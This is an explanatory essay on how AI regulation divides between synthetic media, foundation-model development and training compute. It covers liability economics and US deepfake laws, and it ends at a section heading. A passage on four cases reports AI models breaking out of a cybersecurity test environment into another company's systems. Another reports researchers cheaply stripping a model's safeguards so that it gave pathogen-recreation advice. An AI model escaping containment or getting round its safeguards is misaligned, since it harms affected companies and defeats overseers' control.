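# How AI regulation should divide between synthetic media, model development and training compute

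## What are the three targets of AI regulation, and where does the division come from?

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies build and sell artificial intelligence systems and what people may do with them. It is growing fast. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI. The press calls all of it "AI legislation", although one bill may deal with fake pornography and another with AI systems that escape human control.

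Three targets recur in these laws and in the debate over what should follow them. The first is synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. The second is the development of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The third is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to make such a model. Synthetic media is an output, a developer is an organisation and compute is an input, so rules for each target apply to different people. The easiest way to identify those people is to follow a product from the factory to the person it harms.

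### From the chip to the victim

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, depends like every large model on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which very few companies can supply. LawAI puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use to print the finest circuits.

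The chips go into a data centre, where thousands of them work as a single machine. Some developers own their data centres and others rent capacity from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a white paper from May 2023, describes a supercomputer the company built for OpenAI west of Des Moines, Iowa. It had more than 10,000 GPUs and ranked among the world's five fastest when it opened. OpenAI's staff worked from San Francisco. The hardware and the developer can therefore be in different states or countries.

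The developer carries out a training run in the data centre. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in small fragments called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. A later stage, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions. The result is a foundation model, which is stored as a file. Microsoft observed that moving such a file across a border is "trivial".

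Most people use a model through an app, which sends their requests to the model and returns its answers, so they never handle the model file. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot are apps of this kind, and the company that offers one is a deployer. Grok also began as a chatbot app, but the social network X then built a version of the model into its own platform. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS, notes that this put Grok's image tools before a much wider audience.

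The viewers and the people in the pictures are at the end of the chain. In January 2026 Grok produced about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children, according to Center for Countering Digital Hate research reported in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026). The people in those images may never have used Grok or the platform X. On 12 January the British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Three days later X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, but Ofcom kept the investigation open.

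Rules on training compute act upstream in this chain, on chips, data centres and the training run. Rules on developers also cover the training run, and continue through testing and release of the model. Rules on synthetic media act downstream, on apps, the users who make the content and the platforms that carry it. LawAI divides the chain more finely, into seven stages, with a separate stage for data suppliers. It treats the stages as roles because one company can fill several. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells apps built on them.

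### What the terms cover

Synthetic media is a broad category, and most of it is harmless. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, and that could pass as real. Campaigners and legislators often define deepfakes more narrowly. *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), by the British campaign group ControlAI, counts only material made without the person's consent that a reasonable person would mistake for real, and excludes satire, memes and parody.

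The newest EU rule is narrower still. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI-made child sexual abuse material and AI-made sexual or intimate content without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. It forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates such material, so a rule about synthetic media can bind a company that has never published an image. Fines run to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

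*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives a workable definition of foundation models: general models of language, images, speech or other kinds of data that support a wide variety of tasks. EU law calls them "general-purpose AI models" and distinguishes them from "AI systems". Article 2 of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the two separately as things a company can place on the market. GPT-4 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. Other definitions include an argument. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* describes foundation models as having capabilities "which their developers cannot predict", a description that may well be true but that a court would struggle to use as a test.

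### Counting training compute

Training compute is easier to define because it is a number, the total floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during a training run. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training uses. Chip makers quote a different figure, FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

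**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 in the formula is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The European Commission (2025) gives companies the formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

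Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure that Meta itself reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, the formula should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1 × 10^25, which is some thirty times too high and more than the Llama figure.

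One can also estimate the total from the hardware, without knowing anything about the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators in large part because a data centre operator can make this estimate about a customer. Cloud companies already meter chip use for billing, as LawAI notes.

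Deciding what counts toward the total is a legal choice as well as a technical one. For the AI Act's strictest tier, the European Commission counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments, and accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Applying the short formula to pre-training alone therefore gives roughly the minimum total.

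### Thresholds and caps

Laws use these totals to set compute thresholds, which determine who has duties, and compute caps, which limit how much training may take place. People often confuse the two.

Nearly all the law in force on training compute uses thresholds that developers are allowed to cross. The lowest in the EU is 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. A model above that figure will usually count as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. Several US laws and bills start higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and call models above that threshold frontier models.

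Suppose a law sets a figure of 10^25 FLOP for training compute. If the figure is a threshold, Meta may finish training its 405-billion-parameter Llama model but must then notify the regulator, test the model and put safeguards in place. If it is a cap, Meta must either stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its data, or train a smaller model.

Caps on training compute are still only proposals. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, attributes that risk to "scaling", the practice of building ever larger AI systems, and recommends a global cap. Licensing falls between a threshold and a cap. In 2023 Microsoft proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to get a licence to train and deploy them, with a compute figure initially used to decide which models counted. That figure would be the threshold for needing a licence,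 and would act as a cap for any company whose application failed.

### Where the division comes from

The idea that law should treat these levels separately has a technical root and a political one.

Engineers describe software as a "stack" of layers, each resting on the one below. In its white paper, Microsoft argued that regulation should follow the same structure, with different obligations for applications, powerful models and the data centres beneath them. For applications, it wanted courts and agencies to apply existing law, so a bank that discriminates in lending would break the same statute whether or not it used AI. It wanted new safety requirements and licences for powerful models, and licences for data centres, whose operators would also have to know who their customers were. Microsoft runs such data centres and had built one for OpenAI, so some of the rules it proposed would apply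 to Microsoft itself.

Microsoft's top layer covers not only synthetic media but also lending, hiring, medicine and every other use of a model. Deepfakes became a separate target through politics, and ControlAI's early campaigns show the split being used as a practical agenda.

ControlAI's first campaign concerned the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Leading AI companies were promoting "responsible scaling policies", documents in which a company sets out the safety measures it will adopt as its models grow more capable. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* demanded that the summit not endorse these policies. The group now dates the campaign to November and December 2023, but an earlier version of its *Campaign against Deepfakes* gives October. October fits better, since *Updates from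 Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from before the summit, already mentions ControlAI's campaigning in London.

The second campaign ran in November and December 2023, as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act. Germany, France and Italy had proposed exempting foundation models from the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*. ControlAI demanded that the Act cover these models.

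From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI turned to synthetic media with its *Campaign against Deepfakes*, demanding a ban, with duties for everyone along the supply chain. By June 2024 it had also started a campaign on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which later became its main concern.

These campaigns match the three targets closely but imperfectly. The scaling campaign dealt with the growth of models, which depends largely on compute, but it asked governments to withhold approval from company policies, a weaker request than a cap. The deepfake campaign extended beyond synthetic media to the companies that develop models.

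### The main tools at each level

| Level | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Criminal offences and civil claims | Punish people who make or share certain deepfakes, or let victims sue them |
| Synthetic media | Takedown duties | Oblige platforms to remove intimate deepfakes on notice, as under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Synthetic media | Provenance marking | Obliges companies to mark AI-made content with watermarks, metadata or labels |
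| Synthetic media | Product bans | Prohibit systems that make certain content, as the EU has since 2 December 2026 |
| Model development | Published safety frameworks | Oblige large developers to explain how they manage severe risks, as under California's SB 53 |
| Model development | Incident reporting | Obliges developers to tell the government about serious safety failures |
| Model development | Testing and outside audit | Have developers or independent experts examine a model before or after release |
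| Model development | Liability | Makes developers pay for harm their models cause |
| Training compute | Compute thresholds | Attach legal duties to models above a given FLOP total |
| Training compute | Export controls | Restrict which countries and companies may buy advanced chips |
| Training compute | Reporting and customer checks | Oblige data centre operators to disclose large clusters or identify who rents them |
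| Training compute | Training licences and compute caps | Forbid training above a given total, either outright or without permission |

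## Which harms are best addressed at which level?

A government can address the same harm at any of the three levels. To reduce sexual deepfakes, it could prosecute the people who make them, ban the apps they use, require developers to train models that refuse to produce nudity, or restrict the sale of chips. Restricting chips would be absurd, because hospitals and climate scientists need the same ones. The choice of level depends on what else a rule would stop and whether anyone could enforce it. Justin Curl and Alan Rozenshtein's LawAI primer provides a useful set of tests, and the economics of accident law adds more.

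### Tests for placing a rule

Some harms can be recognised without context. AI-made child sexual abuse material, for example, is harmful whoever made it and for whatever reason. A fabricated speech by a politician could be an attempt to deceive voters, a parody or a scene from a film, and a viewer needs to know where it appeared to tell which. LawAI infers that upstream rules suit harms that can be recognised without context. Downstream rules suit harms that depend on context, because an app maker or platform can see how people use a model and a chip maker cannot.

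Upstream rules are also blunter. Export controls on chips hold back medical research as much as weapons work, because both can use the same chips. According to the primer, few harms are truly independent of context. Detailed knowledge of virology, for example, could help someone build a weapon or develop a vaccine. Downstream rules can distinguish between these uses, but only if someone monitors what people do, and there is a lot to monitor. A platform that screened two billion posts a day and misjudged one in a thousand would make two million mistakes daily.

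Whether a rule should act before or after a harm depends partly on how reversible the harm is and how fast it happens. Nobody can re-run an election because a deepfake swayed it, and a fake that spreads two days before the vote leaves no time for a takedown request. Prevention makes most sense for harms like these, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses. If they wait, they can learn from what goes wrong, but only after the first victims have been harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers need not wait for observed harm, and that modelling, simulation and historical comparison also count as evidence. It adds that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are, so a rule made this way may guard against something that never happens.

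Enforcement depends heavily on how many companies an agency has to monitor. It can monitor three large cloud companies, but would struggle to monitor every firm that adapts someone else's model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes these firms as a large and growing group outside the scope of upstream rules. Where entering a market is cheap, a rule that binds only the established companies may send customers to less scrupulous ones.

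An agency also has to be able to check whether companies comply. It can fairly easily check whether a chip shipment crossed a border or a developer submitted a model for review, but the facts that are easiest to check, such as chip shipments, also reveal the least about harm. Checking whether a company's internal safety practices match its published promises is harder, and the agency has to rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. As LawAI notes, the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so spending money on detection may achieve more than raising fines.

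The last test comes from tort law, the law under which victims sue for damage, and is to find the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. *AI and the law* (2024) explains that making this party liable lets society take precautions at the lowest cost. LawAI suggests that developers and deployers should usually be liable when a system fails unpredictably, for instance by inventing facts, and users when they misuse it on purpose. For material that is harmful in any context, it suggests making everyone in the production chain liable.

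The principle is hard to apply when several parties could have prevented the same harm. Suppose a chatbot gives plausible but false medical advice and a user follows it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the app maker could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have asked a doctor. Nuno Garoupa, an economist of law, and a co-author show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, and neither knows what prevention would cost the other, neither can predict whom a court will blame. Each then takes too little care, partly because any care by one reduces the risk of liability for both. They find that regulation works better than liability in such cases because it sets out in advance what each party must do. AI supply chains, with four or five companies between the chip and the victim, closely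 resemble these cases.

### When to regulate and when to let victims sue

After choosing a level, lawmakers must still decide whether to set safety requirements in advance or leave victims to sue afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that should determine the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

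The case for lawsuits begins with a simple model, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets out. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants to keep total expected cost as low as possible:

**total expected cost = x + p(x) × h**

If the company must always pay for the harm, its expected cost is what it spends on care plus the expected harm. Keeping that total as low as possible is in its own interest, so it will choose the right amount of care without a regulator having to work out what that amount is.

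The model fails when the company cannot pay for the harm it causes. A developer with $50 million in assets might consider a $1 million safety measure that would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The measure would lower expected harm by $100 million, far more than it costs. But the developer cannot lose more than its $50 million, so the measure would lower its own expected loss by only $500,000, and it would save money by skipping the measure. Economists call such a developer "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too, if the accident is big enough.

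Liability also deters less when some injurers are never sued. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If they hold only one injurer in twenty liable, they can charge that one twenty times the harm, so that expected liability equals the harm. This correction fails when injurers can't pay for even the original harm, which is probably true of most fraudsters.

Knowledge is a harder factor to assess. Developers know more about their own models than any agency does, which favours leaving decisions to them and making them pay for mistakes. *Certified Safe* (2024), which examines a system of government approval for frontier models, argues that the threat of lawsuits won't make developers take full account of AI's possible harms because those harms are too unpredictable. The objection is fair, but an approving agency would also have to predict those harms, or make developers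 run the experiments that reveal them.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise puts victims' share of tort awards in the United States at about 50%, compared with an estimated 85% under the country's no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries. But the legal system incurs these costs only after somebody suffers harm, while an inspectorate costs money every year. The cost of safety requirements falls first on developers and then on their customers, whereas victims bear the cost of an accident unless and until they win a case.

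Most accident law asks whether a company was negligent, meaning less careful than it should have been. In Shavell's analysis, a company that takes due care escapes liability even when its activity remains dangerous, so liability gives it no reason to do less of it. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find difficult to judge in this way. A court might well decide whether a developer trained a model carefully, but it is unlikely to decide whether the developer should have trained the model at all. A society that wants that question answered will need a regulator or a statute.

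These conditions seldom all favour the same tool. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that either can outperform the other and that using both is generally better than using one.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Any rule on developers assumes that a model can be more or less safe before anyone uses it. *AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) denies this for most kinds of misuse. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The model that writes it has no access to the page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails.

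Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern with bioweapons and disinformation. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology, and a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A model that never produced a falsehood would still be useful to propagandists, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. In research the essay cites, such stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences, such as email filters and lists of dangerous links, belong mainly where attackers use a model's output.

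Narayanan and Kapoor concede that models should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. They also accept that downstream defences place a heavy burden on everyone else, and that developers have a moral duty to bear some of it. The essay first listed intimate images as an exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented. Narayanan and Kapoor now treat these images as another example of the rule, but add that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudity, since losing lawful nudes matters far less than losing email.

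That correction supports most of the critics' case. A blanket refusal may be worthwhile for nudity, but for every other harm that depends on how much legitimate use it would prevent, which will vary. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) likewise argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds a practical reason to act early. A developer that prevents its model from producing prohibited content does so once, and more reliably than hundreds of downstream companies each building an overlapping safeguard.

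The legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin go much further in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Responding to an IBM executive who had urged Congress to regulate only applications, they want law to govern the technology itself, including research and training. They argue that many risks come from the technology rather than from any one use of it, and that a separate law for each risk would be slow, costly and full of gaps. They add that developers cannot control what people do with a general-purpose system after its release, and that new harms will appear that no legislator foresaw and that only a general review has much chance of catching. They mainly propose requiring companies to get a licence before developing a new AI system or applying one in a new context.

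A licence requires somebody to define "safe enough", which LawAI calls extremely difficult because any set of tests may miss a new kind of failure and developers may tune their models to pass. The argument about phishing also applies, because an official who examines a model before release knows even less about its future uses than an app maker does. Requiring approval for each new context would supply that knowledge, but would also bring back the enormous caseload that made downstream regulation unattractive.

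Arbel and colleagues want to combine systemic regulation with other measures. They support specific laws on fraud and discrimination, see a role for the courts, and call voice-cloning services and deepfake generators "ripe targets for regulation or prohibition". They also admit that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

Researchers at MIT spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million and whose weights they could modify. The model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of result as a reason not to rely on safeguards inside models, while Arbel and his co-authors see it as a reason to intervene before release, when intervention is still possible. Both inferences are sound, at least for open-weight models.

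The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses a working tool. Arbel and his co-authors worry at least as much about systems that pursue the wrong goals even when no one misuses them. An app maker can learn a lot from context about a fraudster, but very little about a model that behaves badly on its own. The case for regulating use is therefore strong for misuse but weak for systems that pursue the wrong goals.

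Some still oppose most regulation of the technology itself. In June 2026, when state legislatures already had 1,500 AI bills before them that year, The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* complained that most proposals focus on tools and neglect the systems and people that use them. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, sorts 28 concerns about AI and finds that only four need AI-specific regulation. It recommends general law for sexual deepfakes and biological weapons, AI-specific rules for fraud, and no regulation for superintelligence.

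### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four very different AI harms. One row combines Shavell's questions about payment and escape.

| Test | Sexual deepfake of a classmate | Voice-clone fraud from abroad | Help with a biological weapon | Model escapes its developer before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable without context? | Partly: nudity is visible, consent is not | No: many cloned voices are lawful | Rarely: most questions are ordinary biology | Yes: the developer never authorised it |
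| Reversible? | The image sometimes, the humiliation no | Sometimes, if a bank freezes the money | No | Only if the developer can stop every copy |
| How fast? | Hours | Minutes | Long preparation, then rapid spread | Possibly minutes |
| Who must be watched? | Many pupils, fewer apps and platforms | Countless callers, fewer cloning services and banks | A few developers and suppliers, but anyone at all once weights are open | A handful of developers |
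| Is compliance observable? | Yes: an inspector can try the app | Poorly abroad, better at domestic banks | Partly: an inspector can test refusals | Poorly: it happens inside a company |
| Who prevents it most cheaply? | The app maker | Disputed | Disputed | The developer |
| Would lawsuits deter it? | Not the pupil, who cannot pay; perhaps the app maker | No: the caller is out of reach | No: the harm exceeds anyone's assets | Yes for minor damage, no for a catastrophe |
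| Best level | Synthetic media | Synthetic media, with help from banks and phone companies | Development, with checks on suppliers | Development |

The classmate's deepfake is the easiest harm to assign to a level. An app that accepts a photograph of a clothed girl and an instruction to undress her receives nearly all the context needed to recognise the harm, and if she is under 18 her consent is irrelevant. The pupil who made the image is easy to identify but has no money to pay damages. For people who cannot pay for the harm they cause, Shavell lists several remedies, including criminal penalties and liability for whoever has some control over them. Here that would be the app maker, so the law can penalise the pupil and hold the company liable without regulating the rest of the AI industry.

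Voice-clone fraud is harder to address. A caller in another country can imitate a grandson who needs bail money, and the police may never identify the caller. LawAI says that chips and data centres become more useful points of control when offenders are out of reach, but that doesn't help here because voice cloning runs on an ordinary home computer. Commercial cloning services could ask speakers to record their consent, which would stop careless criminals but send the others to free software. The victim's bank could delay unusual transfers, but this would inconvenience honest customers. Nobody in this debate supplies the figures needed to determine which of them is the least-cost avoider, and banks and phone companies fall outside all three levels of regulation.

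The tests conflict for biological weapons. Context favours acting downstream, because a model cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist by a single question. Irreversibility favours acting as early as possible. Monitoring partly addresses this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company can judge an account from hundreds of requests more easily than a model can judge a single request, and they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Sellers of laboratory materials can also check their customers, because making a pathogen requires physical materials.

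The tests cannot settle how strict the remaining rules on models should be, because they don't measure how likely an attack is. Arbel and colleagues propose maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Maximin gives clear advice only when all the possible catastrophes are reasons for the same policy. The risk of an attack is a reason for stricter rules, but a severe natural pandemic is also a worst case, and a model that refused to discuss virology would slow the research that protects people from one.

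If a model escapes before release, rules on synthetic media don't apply to anyone, because there is no user, app or platform yet. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in-house when the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the EU's AI Office. Only the developer could easily have prevented the escape, and outsiders would have struggled to check its precautions beforehand. A cloud company can cut off a customer's computing power at once, so it might serve as a second line of defence if it knew what was happening.

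Lawsuits could work for an incident of that size because the victim is a company with lawyers, the injurer has identified itself and the damage is limited. Shavell's conditions would favour regulation for an escape that killed people or did billions of dollars of damage. Both accidents might begin with the same mistake in the same test environment, and lawmakers have to choose the rule before they know which will happen.

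Open weights also change which level is best placed to address a harm. Before release, the developer can often prevent misuse most easily. After it publishes the weights, it can't monitor users or recall the model, and a person who runs a copy at home has no host to monitor them. Regulators can use the tests to place a rule for a model behind an app or for one that anyone can download, but often the same rule won't work for both.

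## What can rules on synthetic media achieve?

Lawmakers have tried four tools against harmful synthetic media: criminal offences, lawsuits by victims, removal duties for platforms and special rules for elections. The United States has used or debated all of them. Its courts have so far left the federal law on sexual deepfakes in force but have struck down several state laws on political deepfakes.

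### Criminal offences

The main American law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It created a criminal offence, which took effect that day, and a duty for platforms to remove images, which took effect a year later.

The offence is publishing a "digital forgery" online. The statute defines this as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

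- The defendant published the image knowingly.
- The person shown did not consent to its publication.
- That person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting.
- What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant meant to cause harm, or publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a child. When it shows a child, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the forgery shows a child. These offences exclude images that count as child pornography because other federal laws already cover them.

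The definition leaves gaps. A man who makes a nude image of a colleague and keeps it on his phone has not committed this offence, because he has not published it. A crude fake may humiliate its victim but fall outside the definition because it is not "indistinguishable" from a photograph. A defendant might also argue that a visible "made with AI" label takes an image outside the definition, and no clause in the Act rules out that argument.

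James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, 404 Media reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The Act's maximum terms are short, so the more serious charges probably account for most of that sentence. Strahler had also threatened his victims with violence, so prosecutors could have pursued him under older laws.

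The contents of his phone are more useful for deciding where to regulate. It held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. Closing any one of those services would hardly have slowed him down, but arresting him did. He was unusually easy for the police to trace, however, because he had harassed his victims with calls, voicemails and text messages. The experts Michigan Public interviewed warned that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

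### A victim's right to sue

Victims can get money under the TAKE IT DOWN Act only if a prosecutor takes up the case and wins. Courts must then order the offender to pay restitution for the victim's losses. The Act does not give victims a right to sue the publisher or the platform. The *Washington Examiner*, in *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* (2026), reported that the Act provides victims with no compensation, but that leaves out restitution.

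Congress had already created a federal right to sue over real intimate images in 2022. That law does not mention altered images, and the Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, considers it unsettled whether deepfake victims can use it. Some state laws are clearer, such as New York's, which expressly includes digitally created images.

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexually explicit deepfakes a federal right to sue. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a guide to the bill and politicians' positions on it, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made such a deepfake of her, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. She would have to show that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility. She could claim damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault,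 stalking or harassment. Alternatively, she could claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later, and could use a pseudonym in court. Under the text passed by the Senate, a realistic forgery would still count as a forgery whatever label accompanied it.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives has not voted on it. House leaders are holding the Senate's version at the Speaker's desk, and a House version has been in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025 (*Riverfront Times*, *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*). Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, warns on its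 campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House leaves for its December break without voting.

A right to sue has two advantages over prosecution. The victim decides whether to bring the case, and she has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities. It will help her much less if the defendant is a teenager with no money or an anonymous account. To identify the person behind an anonymous account, she would first have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to disclose what it knows, which may be only a disposable email address. The bill gives her no claim against the platform, usually the only party with money. The people most worth suing would be those who make deepfakes as a business.

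### Removal by platforms

Many victims care more about getting the image offline than about damages. Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, their success could depend on which form they filled in. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who did not exist, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

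The sample was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. If X removed 12% of images reported for nudity and decided each case independently, the chance of seeing no removals in 25 reports would be about 4% (0.88^25). The audit covered only one platform, and X might have responded differently to a real person who followed up her report.

The law probably explains the difference. US copyright law shields a platform from claims over what its users post if it promptly removes infringing material when the owner complains. Ignoring a copyright report could therefore be expensive, but in 2024 no federal statute created a similar risk for ignoring a nudity report. Copyright was a poor substitute because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so the victim of a deepfake may not own the rights to either the original picture or the fake.

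The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the nudity report its own legal force. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a clear way to request removal. The victim, or someone she authorises, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent to it and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. She does not have to prove who made the image, whether it is fake or what harm it did.

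The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The audit's 25 failures could have cost X about $1.3 million if the Act had applied to the company in 2024, the images had shown real people and each ignored report had counted as a violation.

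It is harder to say whether platforms now comply. Researchers can't simply repeat the audit, because the Act protects identifiable people and someone would have to sign a false request for a person who does not exist. The best evidence would be platforms' records of requests and response times, but the Act does not require platforms to publish them.

The FTC's early enforcement has consisted mainly of letters and guidance. In May it reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the removal duty. It also warned a dozen companies offering "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs, that they appeared to lack a removal process. These warnings are not formal findings of a violation, according to the FTC's template for them. FTC guidance (2026) suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it. In September the agency published *How to report a platform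 that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to its complaints site. There appears to have been no public lawsuit or fine under the removal duty by early December. This may be because six months is a short time for an agency to investigate and sue, but it may also reflect good compliance or weak enforcement.

The NO FAKES Act would extend removal well beyond sexual images. Platforms would have to take down unlicensed AI-made replicas of a person (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill would create the first federal right over AI replicas of one's voice and likeness, and would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work (Tech Times, *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*, 2026). It would also require them to monitor for replicas instead of only responding to requests. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved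 the bill on 18 June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). It then still needed votes in the full Senate and the House.

A singer whose cloned voice appears in a hit song would gain a strong remedy. But many cloned voices are lawful, so platforms would have to judge context far more often than they do with sexual images, and mistakes could be expensive.

### How Britain and Denmark differ

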